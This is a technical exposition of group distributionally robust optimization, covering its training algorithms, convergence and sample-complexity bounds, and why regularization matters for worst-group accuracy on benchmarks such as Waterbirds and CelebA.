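Group DRO looks for the parameters with the lowest worst-group risk, $\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$. Networks train on a few examples at a time, which makes the maximum hard to estimate because noise biases the estimate upwards. Suppose two groups both have a true risk of 1, and each estimate is independently 0.5 too high or too low with equal probability. The larger of the two estimates then averages 1.25. Sagawa and colleagues had the same difficulty with a threshold formula like the one for CVaR, because small samples give biased estimates of its gradient.

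A weighted average of the group risks has no such bias. Since the worst mixture of known groups is always a single group, group DRO is equivalent to

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta),$$

where $q$ ranges over the possible vectors of group shares. This is the game between learner and adversary again. The training algorithm lets both move a little at a time, the learner by changing the parameters and the adversary by changing the weights $q_g$.

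### One round of the game

Algorithm 1 of Sagawa and colleagues starts with some parameters and some weights, for instance equal ones, and repeats four operations:

1. Draw one of the $m$ groups, each with probability $1/m$, and draw an example $(x, y)$ from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$, where $\eta_q$ is the step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
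4. Move the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$, which is an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's new weight.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.5, and $\eta_q$ is 0.5. After one example from each group, the weights become $0.5 \times e^{0.1} \approx 0.553$ and $0.5 \times e^{0.75} \approx 1.059$. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.34 and 0.66, so an example from the second group now moves the parameters almost twice as far as an example with the same gradient from the first.

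This round combines two draws, but Algorithm 1 updates the weights after each draw. Drawing only the first group would give weights of 0.52 and 0.48, so even an easy group gains weight when it is drawn. A hard group gains more per draw, and drawing only the second group would give 0.32 and 0.68. If the model is held fixed, drawing each group once, in either order, gives 0.34 and 0.66.

If the losses never changed, the ratio of the two weights would grow by a factor of $e^{0.65} \approx 1.9$ per round. The second group would have 79% of the weight after two rounds and 96% after five. In training, the gradient steps lower the loss of the heavily weighted group. Once its loss falls below the other group's, its weight starts to shrink.

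The equal probabilities in the first operation are important because without them an easy group could gain weight relative to a hard one merely by coming up more often. In Waterbirds, the largest group has 73% of the training images and the smallest has 1.2%. If single examples were drawn in these proportions, and the loss were 0.2 on the largest group and 1.5 on the smallest, the logarithm of the largest group's weight would grow by an average of $0.73 \times 0.2 = 0.146$ times $\eta_q$ per draw, and the logarithm of the smallest group's weight by only $0.012 \times 1.5 = 0.018$ times $\eta_q$.

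### Gradual weights, minibatches and the step size

Oren and colleagues' earlier algorithm picks the groups with the highest average loss at every iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and consider gradual updates important for both stability and proving convergence.

Training only on the group with the highest current risk can make a model oscillate instead of converging. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, and its risks on two groups are $\theta^2$ and $(\theta - 1)^2$. The lowest worst-group risk is 0.25, at $\theta = 0.5$. With a step size of 0.1, $\theta$ ends up alternating between 0.444 and 0.556, because each step makes the other group the worse one. If each group instead has a weight of one half, the gradients at $\theta = 0.5$, which are 1 and −1, cancel, and $\theta$ can stay there. A smaller step size would shrink the jumps but also slow training.

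Gradual updates also limit the damage from a single unusual example. If one example has a noisy loss of 1.5 when the typical loss is 0.2, picking the worst group can put all the weight on that example's group. With $\eta_q = 0.01$, the same loss moves the group's weight from 0.5 to about 0.503.

The step size $\eta_q$ therefore controls how close the procedure comes to picking a single group. At zero, equal starting weights never change, and training minimises the plain average of the group risks. At 10, if two equally weighted groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.5, one round puts more than 99.999% of the weight on the second group. Very small values make the weights slow to adapt. If one of two groups has fallen to a weight of 0.001 and its loss then stays 1 higher than the other's, it needs about 690 rounds at $\eta_q = 0.01$ to get back to one half.

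Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on minibatches of 128 images and BERT on minibatches of 32 sentence pairs. Averaging several losses from the same group makes the updates to that group's weight less noisy. The average loss over 32 independent examples has a standard error about 5.7 times smaller than the loss on one. But a batch may contain few or no examples from a rare group. If 128 images were drawn in proportion to each group's share of the Waterbirds training set, the batch would contain 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about 22% of such batches would contain none. Drawing each group with equal probability raises the average to 32.

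Sampling every group with equal probability repeats the images in small groups many times. In 4,795 draws, as many as there are training images, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land is drawn about 21 times on average, while each image from the largest group is drawn 0.34 times. This repetition makes it easier for a network to memorise the small group, which is one reason regularization matters so much.

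Group DRO adds little computation to ordinary stochastic gradient descent, since computing the loss and its gradient takes up most of the running time. Sagawa and colleagues measured a difference of less than 5% in running time between the two methods over the same number of epochs.

### How many steps the algorithm needs

Sagawa and colleagues prove a convergence bound, their Proposition 2, for losses that are non-negative and convex in the parameters. The loss must never exceed $B_\ell$, and its gradient must never be longer than $B_\nabla$. The parameters must come from a convex set in which no vector is longer than $B_\Theta$. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the parameters over all $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be its worst-group risk minus the lowest worst-group risk that any parameters in the set achieve. With $K$ as an abbreviation for $B_\ell^2 \log m + B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2$,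 the bound is

$$E[\varepsilon_T] \le m \sqrt{\frac{40K}{T}}.$$

To find a number of steps that guarantees an expected error of at most $\varepsilon$, set the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solve for $T$:

$$T = \frac{40\, m^2 K}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With the three constants $B_\ell$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\Theta$ fixed, $K$ grows like $\log m$, so the number of steps grows like $m^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$. Halving the error takes four times as many steps, and going from four groups to eight takes about five times as many if all three constants are 1.

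The factor $m^2$ comes from drawing one group at a time. Updating the weights requires an estimate of all $m$ group risks, but each draw gives a loss for only one group. For the estimate to be correct on average, it must be $m$ times the observed loss for that group and zero for the others. Its largest entry can therefore be $m$ times the largest possible loss. The error bound is proportional to this entry and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, so offsetting a factor of $m$ takes $m^2$ times as many steps.

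The guarantee applies to the parameters averaged over training, but people who train networks usually keep the parameters from a single point in training. When comparing methods, Sagawa and colleagues kept the model from the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Proposition 2 doesn't cover this choice, even when the loss is convex.

### Better ways to draw examples

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, remove a factor of $m$ by drawing one example from every group in each round. They then update all the weights at once, as in the worked round above. This is stochastic mirror descent, a form of gradient descent in which the measure of distance between old and new values can be chosen to suit the problem. For the weights, that measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each update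 balances raising the weighted loss against staying close to the old weights, and solving for that balance gives the exponential rule.

No estimated risk is now larger than a real loss, so the number of rounds grows only like $\log m / \varepsilon^2$. Each round uses $m$ examples, for a total of order $m \log m / \varepsilon^2$. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a lower bound of order $m / \varepsilon^2$ that Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka proved in 2022. In general, then, another algorithm could reduce the total by at most a factor of order $\log m$.

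The theorem also sets the step size for the weights, $\eta_q$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. With four groups, $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, and the constants that describe the parameters and gradients set to 1, $\eta_q$ is about 0.011. If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, the step sizes can shrink during training instead, which makes the bound worse by a factor of about $\log t$ after $t$ rounds.

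Zhang and colleagues' other method needs only one example per round and has the same order of total cost. It treats the choice of a group as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who plays one of several slot machines at a time and sees only that machine's payout. The method draws the group with probability $q_g$, so hard groups come up more often, and takes a gradient step without any extra scaling. For losses between 0 and 1, it then computes

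$$\tilde s_g = \frac{1 - \ell(\theta; x, y)}{q_g + \gamma}$$

for the drawn group and multiplies that group's weight by $\exp(-\eta_q \tilde s_g)$. A drawn group thus loses weight when the model does well on it. Suppose both weights are 0.5, $\eta_q$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is negligible. A loss of 0.2 on the first group changes the weights to 0.31 and 0.69, while a loss of 0.9 would leave the first group with 0.475.

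Dividing by $q_g$ compensates for how rarely a low-weight group is sampled. Without $\gamma$, a group with a weight of 0.01 and a loss of 0.2 would produce a value of 80, and a few such draws could destabilize the weights. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.01 halves the value to 40. This introduces a small bias but reduces the noise enough for the bound to hold with high probability as well as on average.

The table compares how many examples the three bounds require for an expected error of 0.1 when every constant describing the loss and the parameters is set to 1.

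| Method | Examples per round | Total for 4 groups | Total for 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 of Sagawa and colleagues | 1 | 153,000 | 85 million |
| Stochastic mirror descent | one per group | 38,000 | 1.3 million |
| Bandit sampling | 1 | 38,000 | 0.46 million |

These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that Algorithm 1 is that much slower. With four groups, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, the bounds themselves differ by only a factor of four.

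These proofs took several attempts to get right. In 2022, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao proposed drawing one example from each group and using the same $m$ examples to update the weights for $m$ rounds. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the reused examples influence the weights, which then influence the parameters, so from the third round on the losses on these examples are no longer unbiased estimates of the risks. Haghtalab and her co-authors repaired the method in 2023 by using a bandit algorithm for the weights. Soma and colleagues had applied bandit methods to group DRO earlier, but their guarantee holds only for comparison points chosen independently of the training run, and the worst group depends on the run.

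*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) presents a method that lets the number of examples vary between rounds, which neither of Zhang and colleagues' two methods allows. When the number per round is fixed at any value between 1 and $m$, the method again needs on the order of $m \log m / \varepsilon^2$ examples in total.

### Training sets of a fixed size

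The bounds above assume that fresh examples from every group are always available. If the supply is limited, one option is to train until it runs out and get the risk on each group as low as possible. For this case, Zhang and colleagues multiply each group's risk by its own scale factor, so the objective is no longer the plain worst-group risk.

Let group $g$ have $n_g$ examples. If each round includes an example from a group with a probability proportional to $n_g$, the bound on the group's excess risk is of order $\sqrt{n_{max}}/n_g$, where $n_{max}$ is the size of the largest group. For the smallest group in Waterbirds this is $\sqrt{3498}/56 \approx 1.06$, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Their better method uses all groups in every round, with larger minibatches for larger groups, and the bound becomes $1/n_{min} + 1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_{min}$ is the size of the smallest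 group. The same group now gets about 0.15, close to the $1/\sqrt{56} \approx 0.13$ from learning on that group alone. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

The more common option is to go through the same data many times. The target is then the largest average loss over the groups' training examples, and the cost is computation instead of data. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, present an algorithm called ALEG for this problem. Let $\bar n$ be the average number of training examples per group. ALEG's computation grows like

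$$\frac{m \sqrt{\bar n \ln m}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{m \ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for stochastic mirror descent on the same data. Halving the error doubles ALEG's cost and quadruples the other.

ALEG achieves this by variance reduction. It periodically computes the exact gradient over the whole training set at a reference point, called a snapshot. Between snapshots, it draws one example per group and uses these examples only to estimate how the gradient has changed since the snapshot. Near the snapshot, both the change and the noise in its estimate are small, whereas ordinary stochastic gradients stay noisy even when training has almost converged.

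An earlier variance-reduced method by Alacaoglu and Malitsky (2022) treats the training set as a single sum over examples. Its computational complexity for group DRO includes a term of $m\sqrt{m \bar n \ln m}/\varepsilon$, $\sqrt m$ times the corresponding term for ALEG. Yu and colleagues avoid this factor by sampling from every group in each inner step, which removes the randomness in the choice of group.

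Both complexity formulas give $m \bar n$, the size of the training set, at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln m / \bar n}$. ALEG is therefore useful when the required precision takes more than about one pass over the data. Ignoring constants, this means an error below 0.034 for Waterbirds and 0.006 for CelebA. Such precision may be of little value for Waterbirds, because the average loss on 56 images can easily differ from the true group risk by 0.1. An exact solution to the training problem therefore isn't necessarily better on new data. ALEG also requires smooth losses and convex group risks.

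### Why the costs can add up instead of multiplying

A learner that needs $N$ examples for one group might be expected to need $mN$ for $m$ groups. The bandit method shows why this isn't so. Let $D$ measure the size of the parameter set and $G$ the largest possible gradient, so that $D^2G^2$ measures how hard it is to learn the parameters. Zhang and colleagues' two theorems imply that the required numbers of examples are at most

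$$\frac{40\,m\,(D^2G^2 + \ln m)}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{and about} \qquad \frac{40\,D^2G^2 + 18\,m \ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for stochastic mirror descent and bandit sampling respectively, leaving out some smaller terms in the bandit bound. The number of groups multiplies the cost of learning in the mirror descent bound but not in the bandit bound. With 64 groups, $DG = 10$ and an error of 0.1, the full bounds are about 27 million and 1.2 million examples.

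The parameters only need to fit the current mixture of groups at each step, and a single example from that mixture is enough for a gradient step. The number of groups matters for the weights, because the algorithm must track $m$ risks, one per group. The same stream of examples can be used to update both the parameters and the weights.

Multi-distribution learning is the study of this question for general classifiers. The learner can request examples from any of $m$ distributions and must find a classifier whose highest error rate on any of them is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The complexity of the available classifiers is measured by their VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of points that they can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with an intercept, $d$ is the number of features plus one. Learning on one distribution takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$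 examples, so collecting enough from each of $m$ distributions takes about $md/\varepsilon^2$.

In the simplest case, some classifier makes no errors on any distribution. Several groups of researchers, starting with Blum and colleagues in 2017, showed that about $(d+m)/\varepsilon$ examples are then enough. In a basic version of the method, the learner gives all distributions equal weight and fits a classifier to the weighted mixture, using about $d/\varepsilon$ examples. It makes the average error so low that the classifier can do badly only on distributions that hold a small part of the weight. The learner then tests the classifier on every distribution, using about $1/\varepsilon$ examples from each, and doubles the weight of those where the classifier did badly.

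The total weight grows slowly because most of it belongs to distributions that passed. If a distribution failed in half of the rounds, its weight would soon exceed the total weight, which is impossible. So after a number of rounds proportional to $\log m$, every distribution has passed in most of them, and a majority vote of the classifiers has a low error on all of them. Each round needs a number of training samples that scales with $d$, plus samples for $m$ short tests, so the total number of samples scales with $d + m$, up to a logarithmic factor.

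This saving depends on adaptive sampling. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025), which studies how many rounds of adaptation a learner needs, uses a symmetry argument in one of its lower bounds. If $m$ distributions look alike in advance, a learner that draws $M$ examples can expect to draw only $M/m$ from any particular one. If one distribution is hard and the others are trivial, a learner that fixes its sampling plan beforehand must draw as many examples from every distribution as the hard one requires. An adaptive learner can identify the hard one with short tests and draw its remaining examples from it.

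When no classifier is perfect, the weights have to change slowly over about $\ln m / \varepsilon^2$ rounds. Fitting a classifier to a fresh sample of size $d/\varepsilon^2$ in each round would take $d \ln m / \varepsilon^4$ examples in total. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao's 2022 paper started the work on this general case. A year later, Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, posed the remaining gap as an open problem. They give the best upper bound then known, up to constants, as

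$$\frac{(d+m)\ln m}{\varepsilon^2} + \min\left(\frac{dm}{\varepsilon}, \; \frac{d \ln m}{\varepsilon^4}\right),$$

and the best lower bound as $(d + m \ln m)/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$, $m = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the upper bound is about 4 million and the lower bound about 580,000. Learning on each distribution separately would take about 40 million.

Two papers closed most of the gap in December 2023. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, times a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of $m/\varepsilon$. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) reaches $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. When the number of distributions $m$ is at most the VC dimension $d$, learning on all of them takes about as many examples as learning on one.

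Reusing examples makes this possible. The learner keeps the examples it has drawn from each distribution and adds more only when the distribution's weight reaches a new high. If the weight of distribution $g$ peaks at $\bar q_g$, the learner needs about $\bar q_g\, d/\varepsilon^2$ examples from it for fitting classifiers. The total is $d/\varepsilon^2$ times the sum of the peaks. This sum could be as large as $m$ if each distribution had all the weight at some point, so the proof has to show that the weights don't shift that much.

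*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) improves the bound for problems where the best classifier has a low error rate. If $\nu$ is the lowest achievable worst-case error, about $(d+m)(\varepsilon + \nu)/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough. With $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 0.01, this is 50 times fewer than $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$. Fewer examples are enough because estimates of a low error rate vary less from sample to sample. At $\nu = 0$ the formula becomes $(d+m)/\varepsilon$, as in the case with a perfect classifier.

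These results are most useful to someone who can still choose where to collect data, such as a hospital network deciding how many records to label at each site. They don't help with a finished training set such as Waterbirds, which has 56 images of waterbirds on land, because a sampling rule can't add new images.

### Guarantees without convexity

The bounds for Algorithm 1, Zhang and colleagues' two methods and ALEG all require the group risks to be convex in the parameters. A deep network's risks are not convex, so none of these bounds covers the experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues' evidence that Algorithm 1 works for networks comes from their experiments. Whether some choice of fixed weights could always replace the game also depends on convexity.

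Multi-distribution learning does not need convexity, since its bounds are on the number of examples needed and apply to any set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension $d$. But the bounds don't imply that an algorithm can find the right classifier in a reasonable time. For large networks, $d$ can be far greater than the number of training examples, in which case the bounds guarantee nothing.

*A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) covers optimisation without convexity and includes group DRO among its examples. The usual guarantee for such problems is that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This guarantee can be very weak. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, and if this happens on every training example, the gradient is zero however bad the predictions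 are.

In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for a model with one neuron. The model predicts $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a known function such as ReLU and $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights to be learned. The loss is the squared error, which is not convex in $w$. The learner knows each example's group, but the labels may contain arbitrary errors.

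Let $w_*$ be the vector with the lowest worst-group risk, and let OPT be that risk. (Cao and colleagues also allow a penalty on unequal group weights, which this description leaves out.) Their algorithm finds a vector $\hat w$ with

$$\|\hat w - w_*\|^2 \le C \cdot \mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon$$

with high probability, for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on the number of groups or the dimension. It uses about $md/\varepsilon^2$ examples and at most about $\sqrt m/\varepsilon$ iterations. A vector close to $w_*$ makes similar predictions, so its squared error on every group is also at most a constant times OPT plus a constant times $\varepsilon$. The number of groups multiplies the dimension because the algorithm takes equally many examples from each group instead of sampling adaptively.

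The proof assumes that very large inputs are exponentially rare in every group and that, for any $w$, the inputs on which the neuron is clearly active still vary in all directions. The second assumption rules out the silent neuron described above and ensures that moving away from $w_*$ noticeably changes the predictions in every group.

With arbitrary label errors, no known polynomial-time algorithm gets arbitrarily close to OPT, even with one group, and hardness results suggest that none exists. A constant factor is therefore the best one can hope for, but the one in this proof is very large. The bound on the squared error multiplies OPT by $2 + 20B\beta^2C_3^2$, with $C_3 = 31\beta\sqrt{B}/c_1$, where $B$, $\beta$ and $c_1$ describe the inputs and the neuron. Even if all three were 1, the factor would be about 19,000. Cao and colleagues did not try to reduce it and expect that others can.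 As it stands, the theorem is informative mainly when one neuron fits every group almost perfectly.

Their algorithm also extends the latest change in the group weights before each parameter step. If the weights have just moved from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.34, 0.66), it may use (0.18, 0.82) for the next step. This can make a weight negative, which complicates the proof, but it takes little memory because there are only $m$ weights. Doing the same with the parameters would require storing an extra copy of the model.

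Cao and colleagues tried this update on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a setting far outside the theorem's assumptions. They continued the model's training on a mixture of text sources and compared their update with an existing rule for shifting weight between the sources. After 92.4 million tokens, average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.87% with their update and 48.91% with the existing rule. About two thirds of this gain came from one reading-comprehension task, BoolQ, where accuracy rose from 56.39% to 63.64%. The experiment, which they describe as a preliminary exploration, measured average accuracy across tasks, not the loss on the worst text source.

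## Why networks that fit every training example need regularization

Once a network fits every training example, group DRO has almost nothing left to minimise. Let $\hat R$ be the average loss over the whole training set and $\hat R_g$ the average over the training examples of group $g$, which make up a share $a_g$ of the set. Since losses are never negative,

$$\hat R_g \le \hat R / a_g.$$

For the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, $1/a_g$ is about 86. If ERM has reduced the average training loss to 0.0001, the average loss on these images is at most 0.0086. ERM has therefore nearly minimised the worst-group training loss too.

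A group's risk on new data is $R_g = \hat R_g + \delta_g$, where $\hat R_g$ is its training risk and $\delta_g$ is its generalisation gap. When a network fits every training example, $\hat R_g$ is near zero, so the risk is nearly equal to the gap. Groups can then differ greatly in test risk even though their training losses are all the same. Neither ERM nor group DRO has a term for the gap in its objective.

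### Results with weak and strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on pretrained ResNet-50 and BERT models. They first trained to convergence, for 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. ResNet-50 used its usual weak $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda \|\theta\|^2$ to the loss with $\lambda = 0.0001$. BERT used dropout, which switches off random units during training. They tuned the learning rate for ERM and used the same one for group DRO.

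They then raised $\lambda$ to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, so that the networks could no longer fit every example. In a third set of runs, they returned to the usual settings but stopped early, after one epoch for the image datasets and three for MultiNLI. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, in percent, of ERM first and group DRO second.

| Training | Dataset | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
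|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | Waterbirds | 97.3 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 94.8 / 94.7 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 41.1 / 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.5 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 99.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 / 96.6 | 35.7 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 95.8 / 93.5 | 40.4 / 93.4 | 37.8 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 74.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
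| | CelebA | 94.6 / 91.8 | 14.2 / 85.1 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8 / 81.4 | 78.6 / 83.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

When trained to convergence on CelebA, ERM and group DRO had the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%, and on MultiNLI they differed by less than a point. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does not improve on ERM in this regime. But on Waterbirds group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM only 60.0%, which doesn't fit that conclusion. The standard error is about two points, so test-set noise can't explain the 17-point difference, though variation between training runs may account for part of it.

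With strong regularization, the two methods performed very differently. On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 41.1% to 86.7% with a strong penalty and to 88.3% with early stopping. For BERT, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalties between 0.01 and 10 and found no benefit, but early stopping raised group DRO's accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.4% to 77.7%.

Regularization made ERM worse on the small groups of both image datasets. The strong penalty lowered its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A network that can't fit every training example makes errors on some of them, and under ERM many of those errors fall in the small groups. The penalty shrinks the generalization gaps, but the objective still has to keep the training loss of the small groups low.

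A penalty can also harm ordinary training by making the model rely on a spurious feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression with a core feature that determines the response and a spurious feature that only correlates with it. They measured reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an independent one and computing the covariance between the model's new output and the original response. With more examples than parameters and no penalty, this covariance is zero on average over the label noise, but adding a penalty generally makes it nonzero.

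An L2 penalty can increase a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose a core and a spurious feature, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.9, the response equals the core feature, and data is unlimited. Without a penalty, least squares gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are 0.725 and 0.225, because dividing the weight between two correlated features lowers the sum of squared weights with little loss of accuracy. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the $\lambda$ with the lowest test loss on the source lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature still increases with $\lambda$. Tuning the penalty for average performance can therefore make a model less robust. Their analysis covers ERM but not group DRO.

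### Allowing for larger gaps in small groups

The strong penalty left the gaps unequal. In the regularised group DRO model for Waterbirds, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ \hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\},$$

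where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to be tuned. The square root comes from standard generalisation bounds, in which the gap shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. The adjustment is then $2/\sqrt{56} \approx 0.27$ for the smallest group and $2/\sqrt{3498} \approx 0.03$ for the largest. The two adjusted losses are equal when the small group's training loss is about 0.23 lower, so training keeps favouring the small group after the raw losses have become equal. The adjustments don't depend on $\theta$, so they affect the gradient steps only through the adversary's group weights. In ERM they would only add a constant to the objective, which wouldn't affect training.

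Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, which cut worst-group error by more than a third, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the penalty had already made the gaps more even, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%. With $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the correction was too strong and accuracy on the large groups fell.

The adjustment can't replace regularization, because a network that fits all its training data still minimizes the adjusted objective. With $C = 2$, this minimum is 0.27, the adjustment of the smallest group.

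### Why different weights lead to the same solution

Two methods can both reach a training loss of zero and still produce different networks, because a large network can fit its training set in many ways. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, show when the methods nevertheless end at the same solution. They consider all methods that take gradient steps on a weighted training loss

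$$\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where the weights add up to one and may change with the step $t$. They call this class generalised reweighting. ERM belongs to it, with weights of $1/n$, and so does importance weighting. Group DRO belongs to it as well if each group's current weight is shared equally among its examples.

The theorem is simplest for linear regression with the squared loss. It assumes the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. The weights must converge to positive limits, and the learning rate must be small enough. Under these conditions, the training loss goes to zero and the parameters converge to the same point as under ERM from the same initialization.

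The gradient of the squared loss on example $i$ is the prediction error times $x_i$. Every step therefore moves $\theta$ by some combination of the inputs, and the weights only affect how much of each input goes into it. After any number of steps,

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^n c_i x_i$$

for some coefficients $c_i$. Fitting the data exactly imposes $n$ linear equations on these $n$ unknowns, and when the inputs are linearly independent there is exactly one solution.

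Take three photographs with a land background, two of landbirds (label 1) and one of a waterbird (label −1). One feature records the land background and equals 1 in all three. Each photograph also has a feature that equals 1 there and 0 in the others, standing for incidental details. If training starts from zero, the background's weight is $s = c_1 + c_2 + c_3$, and an exact fit requires

$$s + c_1 = 1, \qquad s + c_2 = 1, \qquad s + c_3 = -1.$$

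Adding the equations gives $4s = 1$, so $s = 0.25$, and the coefficients are 0.75, 0.75 and −1.25. The model has memorised the waterbird through its incidental details. A new photograph of a waterbird on land lacks those details and gets a score of 0.25, so the model classifies it as a landbird. Giving the waterbird half of the total weight, or 90% of it, changes the path of training but not these equations. Deleting one of the landbirds changes the equations and reduces the background's weight to zero.

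Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a linear model of 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Group DRO's weights settled at positive values, as the theorem requires.

For neural networks, the proof relies on an approximation that holds when every layer is very wide. Each parameter then moves so little during training that the network's output stays close to

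$$f_0(x) + (\theta - \theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_0(x),$$

where $f_0$ is the network before training. This is a linear model whose features are the gradients of the initial network, so the argument about combinations of inputs applies to it. Zhai and colleagues prove that the outputs of a reweighted network and an ERM network differ, on any input of length at most one, by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. Making the layers 16 times as wide halves this bound. To make the proof work, they set the initial weights of the output layer to zero, because they had found an error in an earlier proof for the usual random initialisation.

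Classification needs a different argument because the logistic loss never reaches zero at finite parameters. The parameters grow without limit, and only their direction can converge. For linear classifiers, Zhai and colleagues prove that the direction converges to the max-margin classifier, the unit-length parameter vector that makes the smallest margin on the training set as large as possible. This classifier doesn't depend on the example weights. They could not extend this result to wide networks without regularization, because the linear approximation breaks down when the parameters grow without limit. Their theorems therefore don't cover the case closest to Sagawa and colleagues' image experiments, a network trained to convergence on a classification loss with hardly any penalty.

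### Why weak regularization changes little

With an $\ell_2$ penalty, the weights on the training examples do affect the solution. For three photographs, minimizing half the weighted squared error plus $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ with $\mu = 1$ gives the background a coefficient of 0.14 under ERM and 0.04 when the two groups have equal weight. With $\mu = 0.01$, the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.24, almost the same as without a penalty.

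Zhai and colleagues show that this holds generally for wide networks and the squared loss. If a regularised network's training loss eventually stays below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This is because a low training loss means small errors on all the training examples, and in the linear approximation the predictions on the training set determine the predictions everywhere else. The example weights can therefore make much difference only if the penalty is strong enough to keep the training loss clearly above zero.

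The result for the logistic loss is weaker. It guarantees that the regularised network predicts the same label as the max-margin version of the linear approximation wherever that linear model's output is larger than a constant times $1/\sqrt{-\log 2\varepsilon}$. Lowering the training loss $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to one in a million reduces this threshold by less than half, so the theorem guarantees little for inputs near the decision boundary.

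Zhai and colleagues say the theorems support what Sagawa and colleagues had observed, and that robustness requires a significant drop in training accuracy. The Waterbirds results suggest that the drop can be small. With the strong penalty, group DRO still classified 99.1% of the training images correctly on average and 97.5% in the worst group. The theorems concern the loss, which can stay well above zero even when nearly all the images are classified correctly.

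### What larger networks memorise

If all these methods reach the same solution, their worst-group accuracy depends on what that solution has learned. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making a model much larger than necessary to fit the training set can raise the error on minority groups while the average error falls. This happened even when training gave minority examples more weight. From simulations and experiments on two image datasets, the paper concludes that the effect depends on the relative sizes of the majority and minority groups and on how informative the spurious attribute is compared with the features that define the label.

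One explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. Suppose 10 of 200 training photographs show a bird on an unusual background, and the bird's visible features point to the wrong label in 10% of the photographs from each group. A classifier that relies on the background has to memorise the 10 unusual photographs, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise 20.

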